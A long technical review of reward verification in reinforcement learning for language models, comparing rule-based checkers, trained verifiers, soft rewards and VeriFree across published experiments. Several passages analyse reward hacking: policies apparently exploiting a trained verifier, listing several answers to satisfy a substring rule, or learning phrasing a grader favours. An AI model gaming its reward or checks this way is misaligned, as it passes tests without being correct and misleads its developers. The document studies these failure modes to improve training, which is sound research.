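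GPT-4o also served as the verifier. It read the policy's response and the reference answer and returned True or False. Half of the questions went into a first stage, in which GPT-4o wrote solutions and revised them until the verifier accepted one, producing examples of long reasoning for the policy to imitate. The other half went into reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

- 1 for a response that the verifier accepted
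- 0.1 for a response that it rejected
- 0 for a response that did not reason before answering

The policy received the 0.1 for reasoning before it answered, even when the answer was wrong. A separate penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from its starting model.

The researchers checked 200 verdicts by hand. GPT-4o was right on 96.5% of cases from the first stage and 94.5% from the second. Exact matching, which searched the response for the text of the reference, was right on 70.5% and 74.5%. An eight-billion-parameter verifier that they trained on 20,000 judgements exceeded 90% accuracy, so verification doesn't require a model of GPT-4o's size. The paper doesn't report false positives and false negatives separately.

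Reinforcement learning raised the eight-billion-parameter policy's average score on medical benchmarks from 59.8% to 63.9%. The researchers did not train a policy on exact-match rewards for comparison, so the gain can't be credited to the verifier alone.

One of their questions shows why differences in specificity are harder to judge than synonyms. A 51-year-old man has worsening breathlessness, an enlarged and weakened heart, and an irregularly irregular heartbeat with no P waves on the ECG. The question asks for the most likely cause of his heart condition, and the reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", a persistent fast rhythm that starts above the heart's lower chambers. But an irregularly irregular rhythm without P waves is the textbook sign of atrial fibrillation, which doctors usually count among the supraventricular arrhythmias. If the policy answers "atrial fibrillation",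 its answer is more specific than the reference and fits the ECG better.

The verifier's printed prompt includes the response and the reference but not the question. Unless the response repeats the ECG findings, GPT-4o has to compare the two diagnoses without those findings. Adding the question would help, but the verifier would still need a rule for how much detail is enough. A broader answer, such as "arrhythmia", is also true of this patient, and accepting it would train the policy to give vague answers. A reasonable rule is to accept a narrower diagnosis if the facts in the question support it, and a broader one only if it is as specific as the question requires.

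In later work by Su and colleagues, basic and clinical medicine, Chinese medicine, pharmacy and public health account for about 22% of the classified questions in the test set drawn from ExamQA, their collection of exam questions. Their verifier reads the question, which avoids HuatuoGPT-o1's problem. They report results for medicine only in combination with other applied sciences, such as agronomy and food technology, so the effect on medicine alone is unknown.

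### Economics: tolerances, methods and directions

Economics is the third-largest subject in that test set, at 6.7%. The examples Su and colleagues give include no economics questions, so the following ones are invented.

| Question | Reference | Another answer | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is $1,000 due in ten years worth today at 5% interest? | $613.91 | $614 | Tolerance |
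| A price rises from 10 to 12 and sales fall from 100 to 80. What is the price elasticity of demand? | −1.0 | −1.22 | Method |
| By how much does an interest rate rise if it goes from 4% to 5%? | 1 percentage point | 25% | Absolute or relative change |
| What happens to the currency? | It depreciates | The exchange rate rises | How the rate is quoted |

A student using a three-digit discount table would get $614 for the first question. A tolerance of 0.1% would accept this answer, but a rule that compares cents would not.

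The elasticity depends on the method of calculation. Measuring percentage changes from the starting values gives −1.0, while the midpoint method, which many textbooks teach, gives −1.22. A numerical check would need a tolerance of more than 20% to accept both, and it would then accept many wrong answers. Some textbooks also drop the minus sign. The question should name the method, or the reference answer should list both results.

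The exchange-rate answer is correct if the rate is the price of foreign money in domestic money, but wrong under the opposite convention. A verifier therefore needs the question and must identify which convention the question uses.

Questions about the direction of an effect are easy to verify but also easy to guess. If the only plausible answers are "rises" and "falls", a policy that guesses is right half the time. Ma and colleagues used a filter that drops questions a model gets all right or all wrong in eight attempts. It would keep such a question more than 99% of the time, because eight random guesses are rarely all right or all wrong. GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning accompanied the lucky guesses. Also asking for the mechanism makes the answer harder to guess, but it makes the answer harder to compare with the reference too.

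An issue with definitions is how much an answer can leave out. If the reference defines opportunity cost as "the value of the best alternative forgone", then "what you give up by choosing something" is close but omits that only the best alternative counts. An examiner might give it half marks, but a binary verifier has to mark it correct or incorrect. The right mark depends on whether the question was testing the missing part.

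### What happens when the options disappear

A multiple-choice question only has to be clear enough to separate the listed options. Without them, it may have several good answers, but the reference still contains only one. ExamQA has many such questions because Su and colleagues removed the wrong options without rewording the questions. Three of their published examples, slightly shortened, show the problem. The defensible alternative answers were added for this report.

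| Question without its options | Reference | Defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| An activity in which students "bomb" each other with compliments belongs to | Self-awareness guidance | Positive reinforcement |
| The physiological processes that can occur, under light, in the mesophyll and vascular bundle sheath cells of wheat are | Production of ATP and [H] | Cellular respiration |
| Laozi's view here (that the sage knows without travelling) | Denies the decisive role of practice in understanding | Values inner reflection over experience |

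Respiration takes place in both kinds of wheat cell and produces both ATP and [H], so the alternative in the second row is correct and arguably a better name for the process than the reference answer. But the verifier is prompted to require an exact match and reject ambiguous answers, so it would reject all three alternatives if it followed the prompt faithfully.

These answers differ in meaning from their references, so the checker is right that they don't match, unlike in the audits' false negatives, where the two meant the same thing. A more accurate verifier would therefore reject such answers more reliably. The rejections also recur on the same questions, so the policy learns to predict which of several true statements an examiner had in mind.

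It is hard to say how common such questions are. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers match the reference on only 22.6% of the ExamQA test questions, which Su and colleagues take as a sign that the questions are difficult. Some of that score is probably due to questions that no longer have a single answer. Language models sorted about 63,000 disputed judgements in CoSineVerifier's training data by cause and put 6% in a category for defective questions or references. CoSineVerifier's prompt still instructs it to treat every reference as correct and never to challenge a question.

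Rewriting multiple-choice questions works better than just deleting their options. HuatuoGPT-o1 used GPT-4o to make each question specific enough to have a definite answer, and to discard questions for which this wasn't feasible. But GPT-4o could still see the options when it judged feasibility, and the paper describes no second check on the rewritten questions. A simple check would be to have several strong models answer each new question without seeing the reference answer, and have a person review any common answer that doesn't match the reference.

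Researchers could also store several references per question, but they should mark each list "any of these" or "all of these". CoSineVerifier's prompt requires an answer to match all of the references if they are not equivalent to one another. That works for a question with two parts, such as the pressures of ethanol and 1-propanol, but it would reject an answer that gave only one of two acceptable diagnoses.

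### Where matching ends

Matching an answer to a reference works when every correct answer must state the same thing, as with a partial pressure, which has one correct value however it is written. Good explanations of why a minimum wage affects employment may share hardly a sentence, so comparing an answer with a reference explanation reveals little about its quality. For such answers, developers use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one at a time before combining the results into a score. The criteria for the minimum-wage question might be whether the answer considers employers' market power, separates short-run from long-run effects, and gets the direction of the effect right under its own assumptions.

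Zheng and colleagues make a related distinction between verifiers, which assess correctness, and reward models, which rank responses by quality. In practice, datasets mix the two kinds of task without labelling them. Su and colleagues measured agreement between their two language-model judges only on fairly short references, of about four words for exam questions and 30 to 50 words for school mathematics, and left longer and more complex ones to future work. But they also trained policies on NaturalReasoning, where language models wrote the references. One of its questions asks for a detailed analysis of sunlight, entropy and the emergence of complex life, but the reference is a single sentence about sunlight, so a response could match it and still be wrong about entropy.

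Another question from the same collection asks for a proof of the identity

$$\binom{3n}{n} = \sum_{r=0}^{n} \binom{n}{r}\binom{2n}{n-r}$$

with all steps shown. The reference answer is the identity itself, which the question already states. A verifier that reads only the last line of the response, as RM-7B does, would have every reason to accept a policy that copied out the identity and proved nothing.

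## Training experiments: rule-based checkers, model-based verifiers and no verifier

A verifier that recognises more correct answers does not necessarily train a better policy. To test this directly, researchers train two policies from the same model on the same questions and change only the source of the reward. In most such experiments, the policy trained with a model-based verifier scored higher than the one trained with a rule-based checker, by anywhere from almost nothing to 16 points.

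| Study | Test | Trained with rules | Trained with a verifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | ExamQA, free-form | 24.2% | 31.2% | 7.0 |
| Su and colleagues | WebInstruct, free-form | 33.1% | 49.3% | 16.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 58.1% | 60.1% | 2.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Average of six mathematics tests | 55.0% | 57.3% | 2.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 41.4% | 45.0% | 3.6 |
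| Xu and colleagues | HardVerify-Math, answers that rules reject | 58.6% | 68.7% | 10.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Average of three standard mathematics tests | 49.5% | 49.7% | 0.2 |

### Free-form exam questions

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 ExamQA questions and tested it on 6,000 others. They repeated the comparison with three training algorithms: GRPO, REINFORCE (an older method that weights each response by its reward) and RLOO, which first subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same question from each response's reward. Before this training, the model scored 15.0%.

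| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, binary | 24.2% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| RM-7B, binary | 27.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| RM-7B, soft | 31.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 7.0 points is the difference between two REINFORCE runs, one trained with binary rewards from rules and the other with soft rewards from RM-7B. The gain is 4.9 points over the best rule-trained policy, which used RLOO. Because the REINFORCE runs differ in reward type as well as checker, the 7.0 points can't be attributed to the verifier alone. When both checkers give binary rewards, RM-7B leads by 3.1, 1.8 and 2.4 points.

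With REINFORCE and binary rewards, replacing the rule-based checker with RM-7B raised accuracy from 21.1% to 23.8% in the applied sciences, which include medicine, and from 26.6% to 29.1% in the social sciences, which include economics. Accuracy in the humanities rose by only 0.7 points.

Some of the improvement over the untrained model has little to do with reasoning. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on only the reference answers, it reached 23.1%, slightly above the 22.6% that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored without any training on these questions. The smaller model probably learned what kind of phrase counts as an answer on this exam, since 30,000 short answers are unlikely to have given it more knowledge than a model ten times its size. Training with a verifier can have the same effect, which would also raise accuracy on this test.

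The gap was larger on the researchers' free-form school mathematics set, where binary rewards from RM-7B beat the rules by 4.5 points with RLOO and 5.9 with GRPO. Rules usually work best on mathematics, but the reference answers in this set are long and the rules were crude. The conference paper describes the rules as an exact match on the final answer, while the preprint by Su and colleagues says they checked whether the reference appeared inside the answer.

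Neither rule is likely to work well on WebInstruct or NaturalReasoning, the two collections with the largest gaps. One WebInstruct question is whether $3y = 9x$ is a direct variation and, if so, what the constant is. The reference answer is a three-sentence explanation, and both rules would reward a policy only for reproducing it word for word, not for answering "yes, 3". The verifier's lead on these two collections was 7.6 to 16.2 points, depending on the algorithm, but the rule-trained policies probably received very little reward to learn from. A rule with a better parser would have been a fairer baseline.

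A poor model-based verifier can also give worse results than a poor rule-based checker. When Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier without training it for verification, the policy scored 10.9% on ExamQA with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO, both below its score before training. With GRPO it scored 27.1%, about the same as with the 72-billion-parameter judge. The researchers attribute the low scores to the small model's tendency to give correct answers a low probability, which matters when that probability is the reward.

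### From 20,000 to 100,000 examples

Su and colleagues also tested whether more training data would close the gap. Both policies in this test used RLOO and binary rewards.

| Training examples | ExamQA, rules | ExamQA, RM-7B | Mathematics, rules | Mathematics, RM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| 40,000 | 24.0% | 32.4% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% | 63.1% | 63.6% |
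| 80,000 | 18.0% | 34.6% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 65.0% |

By the end of training, the rule-trained policy had lost most of its gains on the exam questions. In mathematics, it almost matched the other policy at 60,000 examples and then fell by more than 11 points.

The researchers conclude that rule-based rewards don't scale, but false negatives alone don't convincingly explain the decline. A checker that rejects many correct answers wastes questions and slows learning, but for a policy to get steadily worse, the reward must favour something that the test penalises. If the rule looked for the reference answer anywhere in the final line, the policy could get more reward by listing several possible answers there. That would lower its test score, because the test's grader is instructed to reject ambiguous answers. If the rule required an exact match, the policy may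 instead have drifted towards short, common phrases that sometimes match by luck.

The preprint doesn't include a plot of the training reward, which would help to decide between these explanations. If the reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, the policy was exploiting the rule.

Rules don't always fail this way. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training with Math-Verify remained stable for more than 450 steps of 1,024 questions each. The scaling test is good evidence against crude string comparison on questions with varied answers, but much weaker evidence against rules that parse the answer.

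### When the verifier's teacher grades the test

RM-7B was trained to imitate the judgments of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also graded the ExamQA test. A policy trained with RM-7B is therefore optimized against an approximation of the test grader, while the rule-trained policy is optimized against a different checker.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are really correct, and let $F$ be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts every correct answer, the measured score is

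$$p + (1-p)F$$

Suppose two policies both answer 25% of questions correctly. If the grader accepts 3% of the first policy's wrong answers, that policy scores about 27.3%. If the second policy has learned to write wrong answers that look more acceptable, and the grader accepts 8% of them, it scores 31%. The 3.75-point difference arises even though the policies are equally accurate, and it is larger than any of the binary-reward gaps in the main ExamQA experiment, though smaller than those in the scaling test.

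These error rates are invented. The real ones could be close to equal, in which case the shared grader would do no harm. Su and colleagues compared the grader's judgments with people's on 500 answers, but they don't report its error rates separately for rule-trained and verifier-trained policies, so their comparison doesn't show whether the rates differ.

Their results on other tests suggest that at least part of the gain is real. They took the RLOO policies trained on exam questions and ran them, with no further training, on standard benchmarks:

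| Test | Untrained | Rules | RM-7B, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics tests, average | 38.9% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.3% | 45.9% | 50.0% |
| SuperGPQA | 18.1% | 22.7% | 25.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 22.1% | 26.6% | 26.6% |

MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA cover many academic subjects with multiple-choice questions, so good phrasing can have little effect on the grading. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a lucky selection of questions is unlikely to explain a 4.1-point lead. However, some of that lead may come from soft rewards. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't include a policy trained on RM-7B's binary verdicts.

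The choice of grader can also favour the rule-based policy. Xu and colleagues used Prime Verifier both to train that policy and to mark three of their four tests, so training rewarded it for using notation that Prime Verifier accepts. The policy trained with TinyV could also be rewarded for answers in other notations, and it may have lost marks for them on those three tests. The near-zero difference on those tests could therefore understate what TinyV added.

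The comparison by Ma and colleagues avoids both problems. Gemini labelled the training data for General-Verifier, but the tests were either multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems marked by GPT-4o, which was not used to reward either policy.

### Stronger rules and smaller gains

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 120 steps on their web questions, once with General-Verifier and once with a checker built on Math-Verify.

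| Test | Untrained | Rules | General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6% | 58.1% | 60.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 26.3% | 37.9% | 39.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 25.4% | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| Mathematics, average | 40.3% | 50.0% | 50.4% |

The policy trained with a rule-based checker achieved most of the other policy's improvement. On MMLU-Pro, it levelled off at about 58% near step 60, while the other policy was still improving at step 120, so a longer comparison might have shown a wider gap.

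This penalty is surprisingly small for rules that, in the same researchers' audit, accepted only 22.2% of the answers Gemini had marked correct. One explanation is that the policy can learn enough from the questions that rules can check. If the run used 1,024 questions per step, as some of the team's other runs did, the policy trained on about 123,000 questions in 120 steps. Even if the rules worked on only 22% of them, about 27,000 questions had usable rewards, nearly as many as Su and colleagues used in total.

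The choice of training questions seems to matter at least as much as the checker. Ma and colleagues compared policies trained only on the mathematics questions with policies trained on every subject, using General-Verifier for both. The policies trained on every subject scored higher on SuperGPQA, by 4.4 points with seven billion parameters and 3.9 points with 14 billion. Replacing the rule-based checker with General-Verifier had added only 0.4 points on that test, although that comparison used a different base model and fewer training steps.

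For their main comparison, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset they chose partly because many other groups use it. Each run took about three days on 32 high-end processors. The model trained with Math-Verify alone averaged 55.0% over six tests. The average rose to 57.3% when a small general reasoning model was added to recheck the answers that Math-Verify rejected. Training longer with Math-Verify alone didn't close the gap.

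Two of the six tests account for nearly two thirds of the total improvement. Accuracy rose from 15.3% to 20.4% on the 2024 AIME and from 37.5% to 41.2% on Minerva Math, while it hardly changed on GSM8K and OlympiadBench. The researchers report the best checkpoint from each run, which makes both averages a little too high and could favour whichever run fluctuated more.

They repeated the experiment on Skywork-OR1 with General-Verifier as the second stage, and the average rose from 58.7% to 60.6%. The score on Minerva Math, one of the two main sources of improvement in the earlier experiment, fell by 3.3 points. The average rose in both experiments, but results on individual tests vary too much between them to show which kinds of problem benefit.

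A more accurate checker didn't always go with a better policy. Two results from this study are hard to square with the idea that recall is what matters most:

- Math-Verify rejects about 12% of a strong model's correct answers on Skywork-OR1 and 6% on DeepScaleR. Yet with Math-Verify alone, the policy trained on Skywork-OR1 scored 3.7 points higher.
- On DeepScaleR answers that Math-Verify hadn't accepted, General-Verifier caught 80% of the correct ones and the small general model caught 50%. The policies trained with them averaged 57.0% and 57.3%.

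Better questions probably explain the first result. The second may mean that General-Verifier could recover too few rewards to change the policy much, since only about a tenth of the rejected answers in DeepScaleR were correct.

In one case, a verifier's resistance to manipulation mattered more than its recall. The verifier the team trained recognised correct answers better than the small general model did, but the policy learned to exploit it, and the best average in that run was only 55.6%. The researchers then trained a policy with the three-billion-parameter xVerify, and it reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME near the end of training, compared with 20.4% at the best checkpoint of the run with the general model.

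Outside mathematics, Huang and colleagues trained on WebInstruct-Verified, the collection behind General-Reasoner, and tested on GPQA-Diamond. The policy scored 41.4% when trained with Math-Verify alone and 45.0% with General-Verifier added. The measured gap of 3.6 points is wider than the 2.3 points they found in mathematics, and they suggest that false negatives do more damage when the data is more varied. They may be right, but GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gap amounts to about seven questions. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the experiment can't establish that the true gap is wider than in mathematics.

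### Questions selected because rules fail

Xu and colleagues designed their experiment to make false negatives matter. They trained on 5,000 difficult questions for which Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers, so the policy trained with rule-based rewards received an unusually unreliable signal. One of their tests, HardVerify-Math, has 250 questions selected in a similar way. Each has at least one known correct answer that Prime Verifier rejects. A language model grades the test.

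One HardVerify-Math question asks which clock shows the correct time more often, one that runs a minute slow or one that has stopped. The reference is a full sentence, and the rejected answer is simply "stopped". (The question presumably means a clock that is always exactly one minute behind, which is never right.)

The researchers also trained a third policy on 5,000 DeepScaleR questions with simple answers, such as plain numbers, using Prime Verifier for the rewards. This run shows what happens when a team avoids the difficulty of verifying answers by choosing questions that are easy to check.

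| Policy | Training questions and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard to check, TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| | Hard to check, rules | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| | Easy to check, rules | 53.0% | 72.6% | 38.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard to check, TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |
| | Hard to check, rules | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
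| | Easy to check, rules | 55.8% | 78.0% | 56.6% | 36.1% |

On HardVerify-Math, training on hard-to-check questions instead of easy-to-check ones added 5.6 points for the first model and 6.8 for the second, with Prime Verifier supplying the rewards in both cases. Replacing Prime Verifier with TinyV on the hard-to-check questions added another 10.0 and 6.4 points. A group that trains only on easy-to-check questions may therefore give up some ability on the others, and a better checker recovers only part of it. The two question sets also differ in other ways, including difficulty, so ease of checking may not explain the whole gap.

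These effects are barely visible on the standard tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, TinyV raised the MATH-500 score by one point and the OlympiadBench score by less than one, and it lowered the AMC score by about one. The AMC percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions, so the 4.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B amounts to four questions.

### Why free-form tests show larger gains

A test's answer format probably explains much of the difference between the large and small gains. Rule-based checkers reward a policy mainly on questions with short, regular answers. If the policy learns general skills from these questions, such as how to set up a problem or check a calculation, it should also do well on other kinds of questions when they are multiple-choice. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, found this kind of transfer in a different setting,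 where a policy trained on data with all mathematics removed still improved on mathematics tests.

A free-form test also requires the policy to write the answer. Rule-based checkers train this skill poorly because they often reject correct phrases, which pushes the policy away from the responses that contained them. After enough of these rejections, the policy may put a number in the answer box when the question requires a sentence, a habit that a multiple-choice test can't detect.

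The free-form results are closer to what people want from a policy that will answer questions in medicine or economics, where users rarely supply four options, but they are also the most exposed to grader errors. Multiple-choice results are easier to trust but miss part of what training with the verifier is supposed to improve. A convincing experiment would use free-form questions and have people grade the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. None of these studies did that for its main comparison.

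The baselines also differ. Su and colleagues found their largest gaps when the baseline was string comparison on references several sentences long. The studies that used Math-Verify found gaps of about four points at most. Some of the apparent effect of the test is probably due to a weak baseline.

### Using the policy's own probabilities

A reference answer can supply a reward without any verifier. In VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, the policy writes its reasoning and answer as usual. A program then removes the policy's answer and puts the reference in its place. One pass through the policy gives the probability that it would have written the reference after that reasoning:

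$$R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning, $y^*$ the reference answer and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The probability is high when the reasoning leads clearly to the reference answer and close to zero when it leads elsewhere.

For a given piece of reasoning, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward an exact-match checker would give. Suppose the policy would write the reference answer 70% of the time after that reasoning. An exact-match checker would score one sampled answer, returning 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree returns 0.7 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing the randomness of sampling the final answer makes the gradient estimate no noisier, and usually less noisy.

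Training uses the RLOO baseline, which subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses. For four responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, the resulting advantages are +0.67, +0.27, −0.40 and −0.53, so training reinforces the first two responses, the first more strongly. Removing this baseline lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's MMLU-Pro score by more than three points.

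The gradient has a second part, which trains the policy to write the reference answer:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[R(z)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

The factor $R(z)$ sets the weight of this second part. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with seven apples when the right answer is six. Two earlier methods would train the policy at full weight to write "6" after that reasoning, which teaches it to give answers that contradict its reasoning. In VeriFree, the probability of "6" after that reasoning is low, so the weight is small. The researchers suspect this is one reason the earlier methods did worse than training with a verifier.

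One experiment compared VeriFree with training on General-Verifier's rewards, using Qwen3 base models of three sizes and about 61,000 of the questions collected by Ma and colleagues.

| Policy | MMLU-Pro, General-Verifier | MMLU-Pro, VeriFree | SuperGPQA, General-Verifier | SuperGPQA, VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 47.0% | 46.9% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion | 63.0% | 63.5% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
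| 8 billion | 65.9% | 67.2% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

The untrained models scored between 33.3% and 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, so both methods raised scores a great deal, and the choice between them made little difference. VeriFree also needs less memory and compute, because it doesn't load a second model and its extra pass doesn't generate text.

The comparison has a weakness that favours VeriFree. The General-Verifier policies were also trained with General-Reasoner's length penalty, which can halve the reward for a correct answer and which VeriFree's reward doesn't include. Both tests are also multiple choice, so they can't show whether a policy trained without a verifier writes good free-form answers. Tests of that kind had already shown little difference between General-Verifier and rule-based checkers.

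VeriFree's main theoretical weakness, like that of exact matching, is that it gives no credit for correct answers written differently from the reference. If the reference is 8/5 and sound reasoning leads the policy to write "1.6" 90% of the time and "8/5" 5% of the time, the reward is only 0.05. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a mathematics training set, the results improved slightly. This suggests that the penalty for having one reference was small in mathematics, but it may be larger in medicine or law, where answers vary more.

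Answer length is a more practical limit. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At 90% per token, a six-token answer has a probability of 53% and a 50-token answer about 0.5%. The researchers kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to remove poor-quality questions. Many of the references in ExamQA would probably be short enough, but most of the explanations in WebInstruct would not.

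RLPR, one of two related methods that address these weaknesses, averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, so a long reference no longer gets a tiny reward just because of its length. It also subtracts the score that the reference would get without any reasoning, so the policy gets little credit for its reasoning when it could already guess the answer.

Conditional Expectation Reward scores the policy's own answer by estimating how likely the policy is to produce the reference answer, given that it produced its own. If the reference is "8/5", an answer of "1.6" gets a higher reward than "1.7", because reasoning that leads to "1.6" sometimes ends in "8/5" instead, while reasoning that leads to "1.7" seldom does. The reward is therefore a rough test of equivalence. It can fail if the policy always writes "1.6" rather than "8/5", or if the same reasoning often leads to answers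 that mean different things.

### One model family and few runs

Nearly all of these policies are Qwen models. Su and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-Math-7B, and they describe the trends as consistent across both families. Their results with RLOO don't support that description:

| Reward for DeepSeek-Math-7B | ExamQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, binary | 9.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, binary | 5.7% | 49.7% |
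| RM-7B, binary | 8.5% | 23.1% |
| RM-7B, soft | 10.6% | 40.6% |

With binary rewards, both model-based verifiers did worse than the rules on ExamQA, and the policy lost 26 points in mathematics with RM-7B. The larger judge caused no such loss, so the problem seems to lie with RM-7B rather than with model-based rewards in general. RM-7B was trained on responses from a Qwen policy. DeepSeek-Math-7B may end its responses differently, which would affect a verifier that reads only the last line. Anyone who reuses a trained verifier with a new family of policies should first check its verdicts on that family's answers.

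The studies also don't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, and two inconsistencies suggest that the variation could be large. In Su and colleagues' main experiment, a policy trained on 30,000 examples with RLOO and RM-7B's binary rewards scored 28.1% on ExamQA. In their scaling test, what appears to be the same setup scored 30.8% with 20,000 examples and 32.4% with 40,000. Both scores exceed the main result by more than the 1.8 points that separated RM-7B from the rules in the main experiment. Ma and colleagues report their seven-billion-parameter policy's GPQA score as 38.8% in one table and 34.3% in another. The verifier's advantage on that test was 1.5 points, or three questions.

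If the scores of identical runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a two-point lead in any one experiment could easily be due to chance. With five runs on each side, that standard deviation would fall to about 0.9, and a two-point lead would be some evidence of a real difference. But this would take five times the computing power, which at three days on 32 processors per run is more than most university groups have available.

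## Soft and binary rewards compared

In the GRPO runs of Su and colleagues, replacing the rule-based checker with RM-7B's yes-or-no verdicts raised accuracy on ExamQA by 2.4 points. Using RM-7B's probabilities as a soft reward instead added another 5.3 points. Their other runs show smaller gains from soft rewards, and a few show none.

### From a verdict to a probability

Before a verifier writes its verdict, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. For the binary reward, Su and colleagues sample one verdict, 0 or 1, and use it as the reward. For the soft reward, they compare the probabilities of the two verdicts:

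$$r_{\text{soft}} = \frac{P(1)}{P(0) + P(1)}$$

If the verifier gives "1" a probability of 0.6, "0" a probability of 0.2 and other tokens the remaining 0.2, the soft reward is 0.75.

The 2025 preprint by Su and colleagues uses a different formula, in which the reward is $P(1)$ if the verdict is 1 and $1 - P(0)$ if it is 0. In the same example, an acceptance would earn 0.6 and a rejection 0.8, although the acceptance should earn more. The formulas agree when $P(0)$ and $P(1)$ sum to 1, which is probably close to true for RM-7B because it learned to write only those two verdicts. Both versions of the paper report the same scores for the runs they share, so the researchers seem to have corrected the formula without repeating the training.

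Using a verdict's probability as a score is an older idea. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" to pick the best of several solutions. They gave the verifiers no reference answer and didn't train a policy on the scores. Picking the best solution depends only on the order of the scores, but in reinforcement learning their size can matter too.

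Soft and binary rewards are equal on average. If the verifier's probability is 0.3, the soft reward is 0.3, and a sampled verdict gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its average is also 0.3. With plain REINFORCE, where the update is proportional to the reward, soft rewards therefore leave the average update unchanged and only remove the noise of sampling the verdict. GRPO behaves differently because it also divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group.

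### What normalization does to soft rewards

The table shows two invented groups of four responses. The binary column gives the more likely verdict. The GRPO column divides by the population standard deviation, as in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training on random rewards. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Group | Soft reward | Binary reward | GRPO advantage, soft | RLOO advantage, soft |
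|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably all wrong | 0.02 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| | 0.02 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| | 0.03 | 0 | −0.52 | −0.08 |
| | 0.30 | 0 | +1.73 | +0.28 |
| Almost certainly all correct | 0.97 | 1 | −1.51 | −0.017 |
| | 0.98 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.003 |
| | 0.99 | 1 | +0.90 | +0.010 |
| | 0.99 | 1 | +0.90 | +0.010 |

With binary rewards, neither group gives GRPO anything to learn from. (If the verdicts are sampled, as in Su and colleagues' runs, the first group still gives no signal about 65% of the time and the second about 93%.)

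In the first group, the soft reward recovers a training signal. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the fourth response has a 30% chance of being correct and the others almost none, so reinforcing it is reasonable. But GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would give a response scored 1 when the other three scored 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. RLOO keeps that difference, since the fourth response gets +0.28 and a response scored 1 in the other case would get +1.

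The second group is more worrying because all four responses are almost certainly correct, yet GRPO penalizes the one at 0.97 more than it would a wrong answer in an evenly split group. A difference of 0.02 could come from an extra word or an unusual symbol, so the policy would learn to use phrasing that the verifier scores higher. Such groups become more common as the policy improves. A filter that discards groups with uniform rewards, like the one in *DAPO*, would not remove them, because their rewards are not exactly equal.

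One remedy is Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, as Gupta and Joshi explain. Another would be to add a larger constant to the denominator. Adding 0.1 would reduce every advantage in the second group to about 0.12 or less and leave the doubtful response in the first group at +0.94. Normalizing over a whole batch also helps. If clear successes and failures give the batch a standard deviation of 0.4, a gap of 0.02 becomes only 0.05. In their preprint, Su and colleagues describe normalizing over the batch in all their runs.

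### Results on exam questions and mathematics

The table shows results from both versions of the study, all with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. Only the preprint reports exam-question results for REINFORCE++, a modified version of REINFORCE.

| Algorithm | Verifier | ExamQA, binary | ExamQA, soft | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 26.6% | 30.3% | 62.7% | 62.3% |
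| | RM-7B | 27.3% | 31.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| RLOO | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 28.4% | 30.6% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
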